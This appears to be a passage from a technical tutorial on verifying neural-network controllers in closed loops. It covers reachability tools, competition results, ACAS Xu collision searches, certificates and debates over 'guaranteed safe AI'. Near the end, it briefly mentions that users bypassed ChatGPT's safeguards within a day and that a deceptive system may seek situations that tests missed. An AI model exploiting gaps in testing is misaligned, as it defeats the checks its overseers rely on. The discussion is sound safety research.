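2. Enclose every state the plant can then pass through during the next T seconds.
3. Check whether this enclosure touches the unsafe set.
4. If it doesn't, take the states at the end of the period as the new current set and go back to step 1.

If no enclosure touches the unsafe set before the horizon, the property holds. If one does, the result is "unknown", as with any over-approximation, and the tool can then simulate individual runs to look for a real violation.

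### Why errors accumulate

Suppose a plant rotates its state by 45 degrees around the origin in each period, and the starting states fill an upright square. The true set of states is always a square of the same size. A tool that stores only the range of each coordinate has to enclose the tilted square in an upright box with sides √2 times as long. The next rotation tilts this box, and the tool has to enclose it in another that is larger by the same factor. After ten rotations, the computed set is (√2)¹⁰ = 32 times as wide as the true one.

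This is the wrapping effect. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) lists it alongside the dependency problem, where a calculation treats related quantities as independent. A plant with a single state variable x shows how much damage the dependency problem can do in a loop. In each period x changes to x + u, and the controller computes u = −x/2, which a network with two ReLUs can do exactly. So x halves each period.

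If x starts in [−1, 1], the exact range of the network's output is [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding the two ranges gives [−1.5, 1.5], which wrongly assumes that the state 1 can occur with the control 0.5. After ten periods, the true range is about ±0.001, but the computed range is about ±58. A better network verifier would not have helped, because the network analysis was exact every time. The tool has to track which control the network produces for each state.

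### How Verisig turns a network into motion

Verisig converts the neural network into a hybrid system so that an existing reachability tool for such systems can analyse the network together with the plant it controls. A hybrid system follows differential equations and can switch between modes that have different equations.

The conversion uses a property of the sigmoid, the S-shaped activation function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For a fixed x, let g(t) = σ(tx). Then

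g′ = x · g · (1 − g), with g(0) = 1/2 and g(1) = σ(x).

A tool that can follow a differential equation can therefore compute a sigmoid by starting at 0.5 and following g for one unit of time. For x = 2, g rises from 0.5 to 0.881, which is σ(2).

Verisig gives each hidden layer its own mode. On entering the mode, the system computes each neuron's weighted sum from the previous layer's values, sets every g to 1/2 and resets a clock to zero. When the clock reaches 1, the g values are the layer's outputs, and the system jumps to the next mode. A final jump computes the network's linear output. No time passes for the plant while this clock runs. A network with L layers of N neurons needs L + 1 modes and 2N variables, plus one variable each for the clock and the output.

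The paper illustrates the conversion with a network of two hidden neurons,

u = 3σ(0.3x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.1) + 5σ(0.1x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.2),

where x₁ lies between 2 and 3 and x₂ between 1 and 2. All the weights are positive, so the lowest and highest outputs occur at the lowest and highest inputs, and u ranges from 5.69 to 6.49. The variable u in the converted system has exactly this range.

Ivanov and colleagues proved that the conversion is exact for every such network, so any imprecision comes from the reachability tool. They used Flow\*, which over-approximates the set of states the system can reach. This makes the method sound but incomplete.

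The Verisig paper also shows that an algorithm can always decide whether a property holds for a sigmoid network alone if the network has one hidden layer and its parameters meet a mild condition. For deeper networks, such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. No algorithm can always decide whether a property holds for nonlinear hybrid systems in general, so a complete verifier for all closed-loop systems cannot exist.

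Verisig covers the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, which satisfy similar equations, but not ReLU, so its coverage is almost the opposite of Reluplex's.

### Mountain Car and the quadrotor

Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig on Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning task in which an underpowered car in a valley must first back up the left hill to gain enough momentum to climb the right one. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. It earned 100 points for reaching the top and lost points for strong acceleration. The task is usually considered solved if the average score over 100 random starts is at least 90.

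The researchers also used Verisig to try to prove a stronger property, that the car scores at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. They split this range into 13 pieces because the controller behaves very differently at its two ends. Verisig proved the property for 12 pieces, which cover 95% of the range, in about three hours altogether. It failed on the piece from −0.6 to −0.59. A simulation from −0.6 scored 88, so the property is indeed false there. An average over random starts can easily hide such a small region.

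The other experiment used a model of a quadrotor with six state variables and a controller with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The quadrotor had to stay within 0.32 metres of a planned path for 30 control steps, which kept it clear of the obstacles. Verisig proved this for all 16 pieces of the starting region, in 11 to 59 minutes each. The controller chooses one of eight actions at every step. If the current set of states allows more than one, Verisig has to follow each, so the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

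Ivanov and colleagues tested how Verisig scales with network size by comparing it, on networks in isolation, with integer programming that approximated each sigmoid with about 100 linear pieces. Integer programming was faster on small networks and on those with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly.

### Taylor models

Flow\* represents sets with Taylor models, and most later tools for closed loops use them too. Makino and Berz, in *Recent Advances in the Validated Integration of ODEs*, define a Taylor model of a function q around a point x₀ as a polynomial P together with an interval I, such that

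q(x) ∈ P(x − x₀) + I for every x in the domain.

The interval is called the remainder. For example, the sigmoid is close to 1/2 + z/4 near zero. If z stays between −1 and 1, the two differ by at most 0.019, so this polynomial with the remainder [−0.019, 0.019] is a Taylor model. If z ranges from −2 to 2, the remainder has to be more than six times as large. In a loop, a wider set of states thus leads to a larger remainder, which makes the next set wider still.

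The polynomial preserves the relationship between the state and the control. In the example where each period halves x, a Taylor model writes the state as x = a, with a between −1 and 1. The control is then −a/2, and the next state is exactly a − a/2 = a/2.

The remainder does not record how the errors in the state and the control are related, so they cannot cancel. Suppose earlier steps have left an error, so that x = a + [−0.1, 0.1]. The control is then −a/2 + [−0.05, 0.05]. Adding the two gives a/2 + [−0.15, 0.15], so the remainder grows by half in every period although the true state shrinks.

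### What Verisig 2.0 changed

*Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) introduced two ways to slow this growth. By then, a version that passes Taylor models directly through the neurons, without solving the sigmoid's differential equation, had replaced the original method.

Shrink wrapping moves the remainder into the polynomial. In the example, the set a + [−0.1, 0.1] runs from −1.1 to 1.1, so the tool can write it as 1.1a with no remainder. The next state is then exactly 0.55a, whereas the old form would have allowed values up to 0.65. With several variables, the new set is usually a little larger than the old one, and every conversion discards information about how the variables depend on each other. Verisig 2.0 therefore converts only when the remainder is larger than 0.000001 and also larger than 1% of the total range.

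Preconditioning deals with the wrapping effect inside the network. Before computing a layer's activation functions, the tool rotates its coordinates to line up with the set. In the example of the square turned by 45 degrees, the axes would rotate with the square, and the box would fit it exactly.

Verisig 2.0 can also process the neurons of a layer on separate processor cores. Its developers tested it on 17 controllers from ten benchmarks. Some of the running times, in seconds, were:

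| Controller | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores | Verisig 2.0, one core | Verisig | ReachNN\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-variable system (B5), 3 × 100 sigmoid | 51 | 196 | 1,063 | 31 |
| Cart with rotating weight, 3 × 20 sigmoid | 50 | 83 | 136 | 13,402 |
| Mountain Car, 2 × 16 sigmoid | 48 | 52 | 33 | – |
| Mountain Car, 2 × 200 sigmoid | 1,241 | 4,311 | undecided | – |
| Cruise control, 3 × 20 tanh | 529 | 1,512 | undecided | crashed |

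ReachNN\* samples the network at many points and fits polynomials to the results, which works best with few variables. The paper's headline speedups, 21 times over Verisig and 268 times over ReachNN\*, come from the first two rows and were measured with 40 cores. On one core, the speedup over Verisig in the first row is about fivefold.

The gain in precision matters more than speed for a user who needs an answer. Verisig 2.0 settled 16 of the 17 controllers, while the original Verisig settled 11. NNV settled none of the 13 it could attempt, but all of these networks use sigmoid or tanh, and NNV's star sets work best with ReLU.

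### Star sets in a loop

NNV keeps state and control linked by writing both in terms of the same star coefficients. In the halving example, the state is x = α. The network's ReLUs split this star at zero, and the control is −α/2 in both halves. The sum of state and control is therefore α/2, so the analysis is exact.

According to Tran and colleagues, NNV can compute exact reachable sets only when a ReLU controller is paired with a discrete-time linear plant. For nonlinear plants, it computes an over-approximation by combining star sets for the network with zonotopes from CORA for the plant.

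Their main closed-loop example is adaptive cruise control. A car travels at about 30 metres per second behind another car, which suddenly brakes. A network with five layers of 20 ReLUs sets the following car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. For the next five seconds, the distance in metres must stay at or above

10 + 1.4 · v,

where v is the following car's speed.

With a linear model of the cars, NNV proved this in 9.6 seconds for a leading car that starts at 29 to 30 metres per second. If the leading car starts below 27 metres per second, the property fails. Tran and colleagues then added air resistance, which makes the model nonlinear, and the property failed for every range of speeds they tested. They found this surprising and explained that they had trained the network with the linear model.

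At 30 metres per second, the added term lowers the acceleration that a car settles at by only 0.045 metres per second squared, while the leading car's braking command is 5. A closed-loop proof can therefore depend on details of the plant model that look negligible.

### ARCH-COMP 2026

The closed-loop counterpart of VNN-COMP is a category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of verification tools for physical systems. Its organisers do not rank the tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four entrants on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same server. Verisig had entered in earlier years, and *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) still lists NNV among the previous year's five tools.

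The four tools keep track of the link between state and control in different ways:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, whose noise terms can be multiplied together, for both network and plant.
- CROWN-Reach, from the α,β-CROWN group, bounds the network with CROWN and inserts the resulting linear formulas into Flow\*'s Taylor models of the plant.
- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems* (2021) introduced its method for converting one into the other and back.
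- immrax combines CROWN with intervals or polytopes, and assumes that the network reads the state continuously instead of every T seconds.

The table shows the results for 11 of the benchmarks, with times in seconds. A dash means that the tool has no result.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.12 | proved, 0.49 |
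| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU | proved, 9.0 | proved, 2.9 | – | proved, 66 |
| Same, sigmoid | proved, 4.7 | proved, 7.1 | proved, 0.04 | proved, 0.15 |
| Same, tanh output | proved, 2.4 | proved, 5.9 | proved, 0.04 | proved, 0.12 |
| Unicycle | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | – | proved, 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.65 | refuted, 0.03 | proved, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | open | proved, 67 | – | proved, 825 |
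| Double pendulum, "more robust" | refuted, 5.6 | refuted, 1.2 | – | refuted, 0.39 |
| Airplane | refuted, 6.8 | refuted, 6.1 | – | refuted, 1.9 |
| Attitude control | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | unclear, 0.92 | proved, 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | – | open |
| Navigation, standard training | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | – | open |
| Navigation, robust training | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 33 | proved, 7.6 |
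| Spacecraft docking | open | – | – | open |
| Cart and pole | proved for a smaller set, 227 | open | – | – |

The opposite verdicts on the single pendulum are compatible because they concern different versions of the controller. With continuous readings, a simulated pendulum fails to reach the required range within half a second, while the other three tools proved that the sampled version succeeds. The immrax proofs in the table also apply only to a controller that takes continuous readings. On attitude control, the report's summary table marks the immrax result as refuted, but its text describes the property as verified by immrax.

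The two double pendulum controllers must meet different limits, so the failure of the one called "more robust" does not show that it is worse.

The cruise control task is easier than the one on which NNV's nonlinear model failed. The leading car brakes with a command of 2 instead of 5, and the cars start at least 26 metres farther apart than required, instead of 6.

An ordinary simulation only approximates motion in continuous time, so a counterexample it finds may not be real. CORA therefore simulates random runs and, when one violates the specification, encloses that run using reachability analysis to confirm the counterexample.

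The verdicts hardly changed from 2025. JuliaReach became faster on several benchmarks after its developers rewrote its Taylor model libraries, and the time for its double pendulum proof fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### VerticalCAS by hand

The remaining benchmark, VerticalCAS, is a collision avoidance system from the same family as ACAS Xu, but it advises pilots to climb or descend rather than turn. It consists of nine small networks, one for each previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs.

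At the start, the aircraft is 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and descending towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The vertical gap must stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds. For each second, a tool computes a set containing all possible states, bounds the current network's nine scores over that set and determines which advisory has the best score. CROWN-Reach checks that a single advisory is best for the whole set, which is the kind of property checked when verifying a network in isolation. The tool then calculates the aircraft's possible states one second later.

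If the aircraft starts d feet above the intruder, descends at v feet per second and accelerates upwards at a constant rate a, the gap after k seconds is

d − k·v + a·k²/2.

The milder advisories to climb or to stop descending let the pilot choose among three accelerations: 8.05, 9.4 or 10.7 feet per second squared. Take d = 129 and v = 22.5. With the middle acceleration, the gap is 102.8 feet after two seconds and 103.8 after three, and then it widens. With the weakest, it is 100.1 feet after two seconds and 97.7 after three, which breaks the rule. CORA and CROWN-Reach reached the same verdicts:

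| Descent rate (feet per second) | Pilot always picks the middle acceleration | Pilot always picks the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | refuted |
| 25.5 | refuted | refuted |
| 28.5 | refuted | refuted |

The proof for 22.5 also implies that the network reacts immediately. If it had advised "clear of conflict" in the first second and the pilot had kept descending at the same rate, the gap would have been at most 89.4 feet a second later.

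No controller could satisfy the property at the two highest rates. At 25.5 feet per second, even the strongest acceleration leaves a vertical gap of only 99.5 feet after two seconds if the gap starts at 129 feet. At 28.5 feet per second, the gap becomes too small even if it starts at 133 feet. These refutations therefore reflect an unachievable requirement, much as with ACAS Xu property 2. They also do not show a collision, because a near mid-air collision requires the aircraft to be within 500 feet horizontally as well, and after ten seconds they are still 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

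The official property covers every choice the pilot might make. Three options per second give up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. The tools instead checked one or both of the fixed rules in the table, each in under 0.4 seconds. A proof for the worst choice at every step does not necessarily cover the other sequences, because a different path could lead the network to give different advice.

### Network size and time horizon

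Sasaki and colleagues describe the networks in these benchmarks as fairly simple. None has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The largest classifier that Tjeng and colleagues verified in isolation, whose ReLUs were mostly stable, was over a hundred times as large. A closed-loop tool must analyse the network again at every control step, starting from a set that already contains the errors of all previous steps. Larger networks also add more error per step. In the Mountain Car tests of Ivanov and colleagues, the remainder grew significantly faster with larger controllers.

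How far ahead a tool can verify a system often depends more on the number of control steps than on the number of seconds. VerticalCAS needs ten steps, and cruise control and the quadrotor need 50 each. The cart and pole task lasts ten seconds, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so it needs 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this frequency is why most tools fail on it. CORA succeeded only after the starting range of each of the four variables was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

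Spacecraft docking takes only 40 steps, but no tool has proved that the spacecraft obeys its speed limit from every state in the full starting set. The limit depends on the distance to the target through a nonlinear formula, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this formula. The narrow margin probably contributes. At one corner of the starting set, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second where the limit is 0.403, so even a small overestimate of its speed exceeds the limit. JuliaReach proved the property once its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

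Splitting the starting set into pieces, as branch and bound does with an input box, slows the growth of errors. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor and needed almost an hour. Both kinds of splitting become impractical with many uncertain variables.

Training can also make a loop easier to verify. The navigation benchmark has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The first was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the second with an algorithm that computes with whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds on the first controller and 2.3 seconds on the second, and JuliaReach could prove the property only for the second.

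## Why a verified network can sit in an unsafe system

Suppose a verifier has proved that a car's network commands braking at 6 m/s² whenever a stationary obstacle is within 20 metres. Beyond that distance, the network keeps the car at a constant speed. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second this is 400/12, or 33.3 metres, so the car hits the obstacle at almost 13 metres per second even though the proved property holds.

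At 15 metres per second the car needs 18.75 metres to stop, which is 1.25 metres less than the 20-metre braking threshold. But the network reads the distance only every 0.1 seconds, and the car covers 1.5 metres between readings. If one reading comes just before the car gets within 20 metres, the next comes at 18.5 metres. The car then starts to brake 0.25 metres too late and hits the obstacle at 1.7 metres per second.

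The proof is correct, but the property leaves out the car's speed, its brakes and the timing of the readings, so a better verifier would not prevent either collision. Sasaki and colleagues note that most research still verifies networks in isolation.

### Collisions in ACAS Xu

The ten ACAS Xu properties that Reluplex checked have the same limitation, since each concerns a single advisory. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) studied whole encounters, looking for cases where an aircraft follows every advisory and still comes within 500 feet of an intruder at the same altitude, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

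The analysis assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys each advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. Real conditions are less favourable, so a failure under these assumptions is hard to excuse.

The method works backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all collision states into small pieces by position, speed, heading and last advisory.
2. For each piece, compute the exact set of states one second earlier. At a fixed turn rate the motion is linear, so star sets can represent it without error.
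3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the network on every grid point. Keep only the states where the network really would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

If tracing backward from every piece eventually leaves no earlier states, no encounter can end in a collision. If it reaches a state beyond 60,760 feet, an encounter that starts there can end in a collision.

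Because of the rounding, step 3 only has to run the network a finite number of times, so the network's size and activation functions don't matter. But the method therefore analyses a slightly different controller, one that rounds its inputs. Bak and Tran replayed each collision on the original networks and used a finer grid if it did not recur. They proved that this process eventually either shows the rounded system to be safe or finds a collision in the original one, but a safety proof for the rounded system does not carry over to the original networks.

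The first grid had 1,267,200 pieces. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the same collision occurred with the original networks. Bak and Tran describe four encounters in detail.

| Encounter | What happens |
|---|---|
| Slow aircraft, fast intruder | The network orders a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft is too slow to get away |
| Tail chase | The aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the network turns it back |
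| Aircraft at 964 feet per second, vertical separation lost after 75 seconds | The aircraft collides despite its high speed |
| Intruder at 390 feet per second | After more than two and a half minutes, the advice switches from weak left to strong right, seconds before the collision |

In the last encounter, the switch happens when the angle to the intruder passes from −π to π. The two values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

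These collisions do not contradict the Reluplex proofs. Any turn satisfies Property 3, for example, even one into the intruder's path. The last encounter involves more than 150 advisories in a row, and none of the ten properties limits how close the aircraft may come by the end.

Random simulation is a poor substitute for this search. An earlier evaluation of the prototype had simulated 1.5 million encounters, and Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of that size without sensor noise. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near-collisions on average. With changing altitude the average was 0.07, so more than nine in ten batches would contain none. The simulated collisions nearly always involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. At equal altitude, the non-intruding aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in a simulated collision, while the backward search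 found a collision with it flying at 882.

The tail chase shows a weakness in how developers usually evaluate such systems. They compare the number of near-collisions with and without the system, so a system can do well even if it causes some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft carrying it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million pieces and took 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found collisions. Few unmanned aircraft fly fast enough for the proof to apply, since 1,000 feet per second is about nine tenths of the speed of sound at sea level. The networks were early prototypes, so none of these results describes a system in service.

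### Images that nobody can define

Bak and Tran could list every collision because seven numbers describe an encounter. A camera image has no such short description, so most image benchmarks use small boxes around test images, within which each pixel may change by at most ε. A new photograph is very unlikely to lie in any of these boxes. For example, if a cloud darkens a scene by 5%, a pixel with value 200 out of 255 drops by 10, but a box with ε = 1/255 only allows it to change by 1.

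A property would have to cover every image the camera might deliver to support a claim about a whole car. For example, the property might require the network to report a pedestrian in every image that contains one, but nobody has a formula that defines that set of images. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states that no established method can model the range of real images a system may encounter.

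Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a second network in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. Their controller steers an aircraft along a runway using a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make images that a rival network cannot distinguish from real ones. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two free numbers that account for other variation, such as the position of the painted dashes. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

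Closed-loop verification then becomes feasible. Sydney Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each and computed which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as its heading is not too far off. If it starts within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the right heading, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

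This guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. The generator has four inputs, so its images form at most a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space, and almost any camera noise moves a real image off that surface. Even the training images are unlikely to lie exactly on the surface, as Sydney Katz and colleagues acknowledge. They measured the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one, which helped them reject a generator that could only draw the gaps between the dashes. But a short distance does not guarantee that the controller reacts the same way to both images.

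A verifier could also cover a small box around every generated image, and the researchers suggest combining the two kinds of variation in future work. The result would still depend on how well the training images represent reality. All 10,000 came from a flight simulator and showed a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The researchers left other weather and times of day for later. They also narrowed the range of the two free numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often drew flawed images near the edges. This removed 36% of the combinations from the proof.

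### Boxes that contain no sentences

Text adds another difficulty. A language system converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a verifier can check a box of embeddings. Most points in that box do not correspond to any sentence, whereas every point in a box of images is an image. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) calls this mismatch the embedding gap.

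Their main example is a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human, because proposed laws would require it to answer truthfully. Users can phrase this question in countless ways. Casadio and colleagues therefore report two measures:

- Verifiability is the share of boxes for which the verifier proves that the classifier always gives the right answer.
- Generalisability is the share of new sentences with the same meaning whose embeddings fall inside the boxes.

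Smaller boxes are easier to verify but contain fewer sentences. In the extreme case, a tool can verify every box even though no new sentence falls into any of them. A report that gives only the share of boxes verified may therefore describe a guarantee that never applies to new sentences.

Casadio and colleagues improved both measures by building boxes from rephrased sentences. For example, they take one question, generate six variants, embed all seven, rotate the coordinates to fit them and draw the smallest box around them. In their experiments, these boxes were easier to verify and captured more new sentences than fixed-size boxes around single questions. Training the classifier against attacks inside the new boxes helped further. However, a program generated the sentences used to measure generalisability, and real users may write different ones.

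A box can also contain sentences with a different meaning. The language model Vicuna rephrased a question about whether the chatbot is human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" This no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If its embedding lies in a verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it as an identity question. Casadio and colleagues can shrink a box to exclude such sentences, but only those already in their data.

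### Wrong models of the world

Even if the inputs are described perfectly, the system can be unsafe if its physics differs from the model. On a wet road, the car from the opening example might brake at only 4 m/s². At 15 m/s, it would then need 28 metres to stop instead of 18.75. NNV's cruise control proof failed after a much smaller change, when the tool's developers added air resistance to the model.

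Human behavior is harder to model than roads. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would undermine a safety record from earlier years. They also note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. They think engineers can write an adequate model by hand where the surroundings are known or controllable, and cite work on self-driving cars by Ivanov and colleagues as an example.

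Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for how model errors weaken a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most p in each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the model has a probability p = 0.001 of being wrong at each step, and there are ten steps per second, a proof covering five seconds of driving guarantees safety with a probability of at least 95%. For five minutes, the guarantee falls to 5%. Even if p is one in a million, the guarantee for an hour of driving is 96.5%. These are lower limits, since a wrong model does not always lead to an accident. Still, a proof about a long period means little unless the model is very accurate.

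### Contracts between components

One remedy is to write down what each component may assume and what it must deliver in return. Engineers call such a pair a contract. If the contracts fit together, the safety of the whole follows from separate checks of its parts. For the car, they could look like this:

| Component | Assumes | Delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | A stationary obstacle in view | A reading every 0.1 s that is at most 0.5 m too high |
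| Network | Such a reading and the exact speed v | A braking command whenever the reading is below v²/12 + 0.1v + 0.5 |
| Brakes | A dry road | At least 6 m/s², without delay |

The network's threshold is the sum of the braking distance, the distance travelled before the next reading and the sensor error. This sum is 20.75 metres at 15 metres per second and 35.8 metres at 20 metres per second, so a rule with a fixed distance of 20 metres fails at both speeds.

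A verifier can check the network's contract in isolation. The threshold is a curve, but the verifier can cover the region below it with slightly larger, straight-edged regions. Contracts make an isolated proof useful because someone has derived the property from what the car needs.

This works here because distance is a number. Nobody can write the sensor's row for a pedestrian detector as a condition on pixels. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that some AI components have no formal specification, and describe research that tries to infer contracts for them automatically. Engineers can still state the goal for the whole car, such as keeping a minimum distance from people, and assume a limit on how often or how badly the detector errs, but they have to support that assumption by testing.

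### Certificates for all future steps

Contracts say how the parts fit together but leave open how to prove that repeated steps stay safe. A barrier certificate does this with a function B of the system's state that meets three conditions:

- B is at least 0 in every starting state.
- B is below 0 in every unsafe state.
- If B is at least 0 at one step, it is still at least 0 at the next.

If all three hold, the system can never become unsafe. The verifier only has to check a single step, so it avoids the errors that build up when a tool follows a set of states through many steps.

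For the car, with exact readings, a suitable function is the distance left over after an emergency stop,

B = d − v²/12,

where d is the distance to the obstacle. While the car brakes at 6 m/s², B stays constant, because the distance it covers is exactly the reduction in its braking distance. While it coasts, B falls by 0.1v between readings. The rule to brake below v²/12 + 0.1v therefore keeps B at or above 0.

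The original rule fails this check. At 15 metres per second and 20.1 metres from the obstacle, B is 1.35. The network does not brake yet, so at the next reading the distance is 18.6 metres and B is −0.15. The failed check reveals the flaw without simulating the whole stop.

A Lyapunov function is a similar certificate for stability. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step. For the plant from the previous section, whose state x halves in each period, |x| is such a function. For more complicated systems, developers train a second network as the certificate. The verifier then checks these conditions on one function that combines the controller, the plant model and the certificate. The competition benchmarks cersyve and lsnc contain questions about such certificates, and the 22-hour quadrotor proof with α,β-CROWN was also about stability.

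A certificate depends on the plant model as much as any other proof does. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 6, B falls by about half a metre per reading at 15 m/s, and the third condition no longer holds.

### Monitors and backup systems

A monitor can check such assumptions while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that self-driving cars include monitors for the conditions under which their proofs hold, such as weather or the kind of road. If a condition fails, the car would switch to a backup system with fewer requirements and weaker assumptions.

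The monitor has to act in time. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that detects the wet road only when it brakes, about 20 metres from the obstacle, cannot avoid hitting it, because it needs 28 metres to stop. A useful monitor has to estimate the road's grip beforehand and slow the car. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want backup action to be predictive.

Perception is again the hardest part, because a monitor would have to recognise a pedestrian itself to notice that the camera had missed one. A second type of sensor can help. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. Failures with a common cause, such as an unusual shape that confuses both sensors, raise that rate, and a proof about either network cannot establish by how much.

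### What aviation can use

A proof about a network can still support part of a safety argument. For example, a proof that Collins Aerospace's network keeps its estimate of a component's remaining life within the expected range rules out one kind of error. Whether mechanics replace the part in time also depends on the sensors, the accuracy of the estimate and the maintenance schedule.

Bak and Tran suggest keeping the rounding step in the finished product, so that the controller behaves like a large lookup table and a closed-loop proof applies to the system that flies. They expect a small loss in performance. The method needs a controller with few inputs, because each additional input multiplies the number of grid points. With both aircraft's speeds fixed, they proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 61 seconds. An earlier analysis of a simpler relative of ACAS Xu at the same speeds had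 taken 227 hours of processor time.

A collision avoidance system cannot realistically be required to prevent every collision, because a faster intruder that deliberately steers towards the aircraft can always hit it. Developers therefore assess these systems with a risk score. Closed-loop verification can supplement that score by ruling out collisions under stated conditions, or by finding encounters in which the system makes a collision more likely.

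### Proofs for general AI systems

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend guarantees of this kind to much more capable AI. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it has three things: a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Without a world model, they write, a verifier can only relate inputs to outputs, but the aim is to control outcomes.

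One argument against relying on tests is that testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of release. An attacker or a deceptive system may also look for situations that the tests left out.

The proposal grades each of the three parts on a scale, which helps show where a guarantee is weak. The runway proof by Sydney Katz and colleagues would rank near the top for its verifier, since it gives a sound proof. But a strong verifier cannot make up for the proof's camera model, which would rank at level 1 out of 5, the level for a trained simulator whose workings nobody understands.

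Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can build adequate world models for the threats that matter most. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, one would need detailed data about a human body's starting condition and a far better simulation than any that exists to predict the sequence's effects on it. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, conceding in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic.

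Hatfield-Dodds takes a similar view in a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says such proofs would require something like a thousand years of progress in biology, and notes that researchers don't know what much of human RNA does.

Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of specification. Dalrymple and colleagues list DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier early goals. If "certain pathogens" means sequences on a fixed list, verification requires comparing strings, not simulating a body. Dickson's objection applies to the broader guarantee that a machine will never produce anything harmful. The narrower guarantee is achievable, but it would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, including those of new pathogens, which are the main reason to worry about AI in biology.

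Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. Second, if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

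The last reply is right, but it is a better argument for writing assumptions down than for expecting strong guarantees from them. The reply about dangerous planners is weaker than it looks, because a planner needs a model that works only along the path it chooses, and can correct mistakes on the way, while a safety proof needs a model that covers every path the system might take. The reply about uncertainty is sound in principle, but someone has to estimate the uncertainty, and under the rule (1 − p)ⁿ even a modest amount quickly erodes a guarantee.

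Rice's theorem, the basis of another common objection, does not rule out the proposal. The theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is safe, but engineers don't have to verify every possible program and can reject any design they cannot verify. Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss replacing neural networks, or important parts of them, with conventional software that is easier to check.

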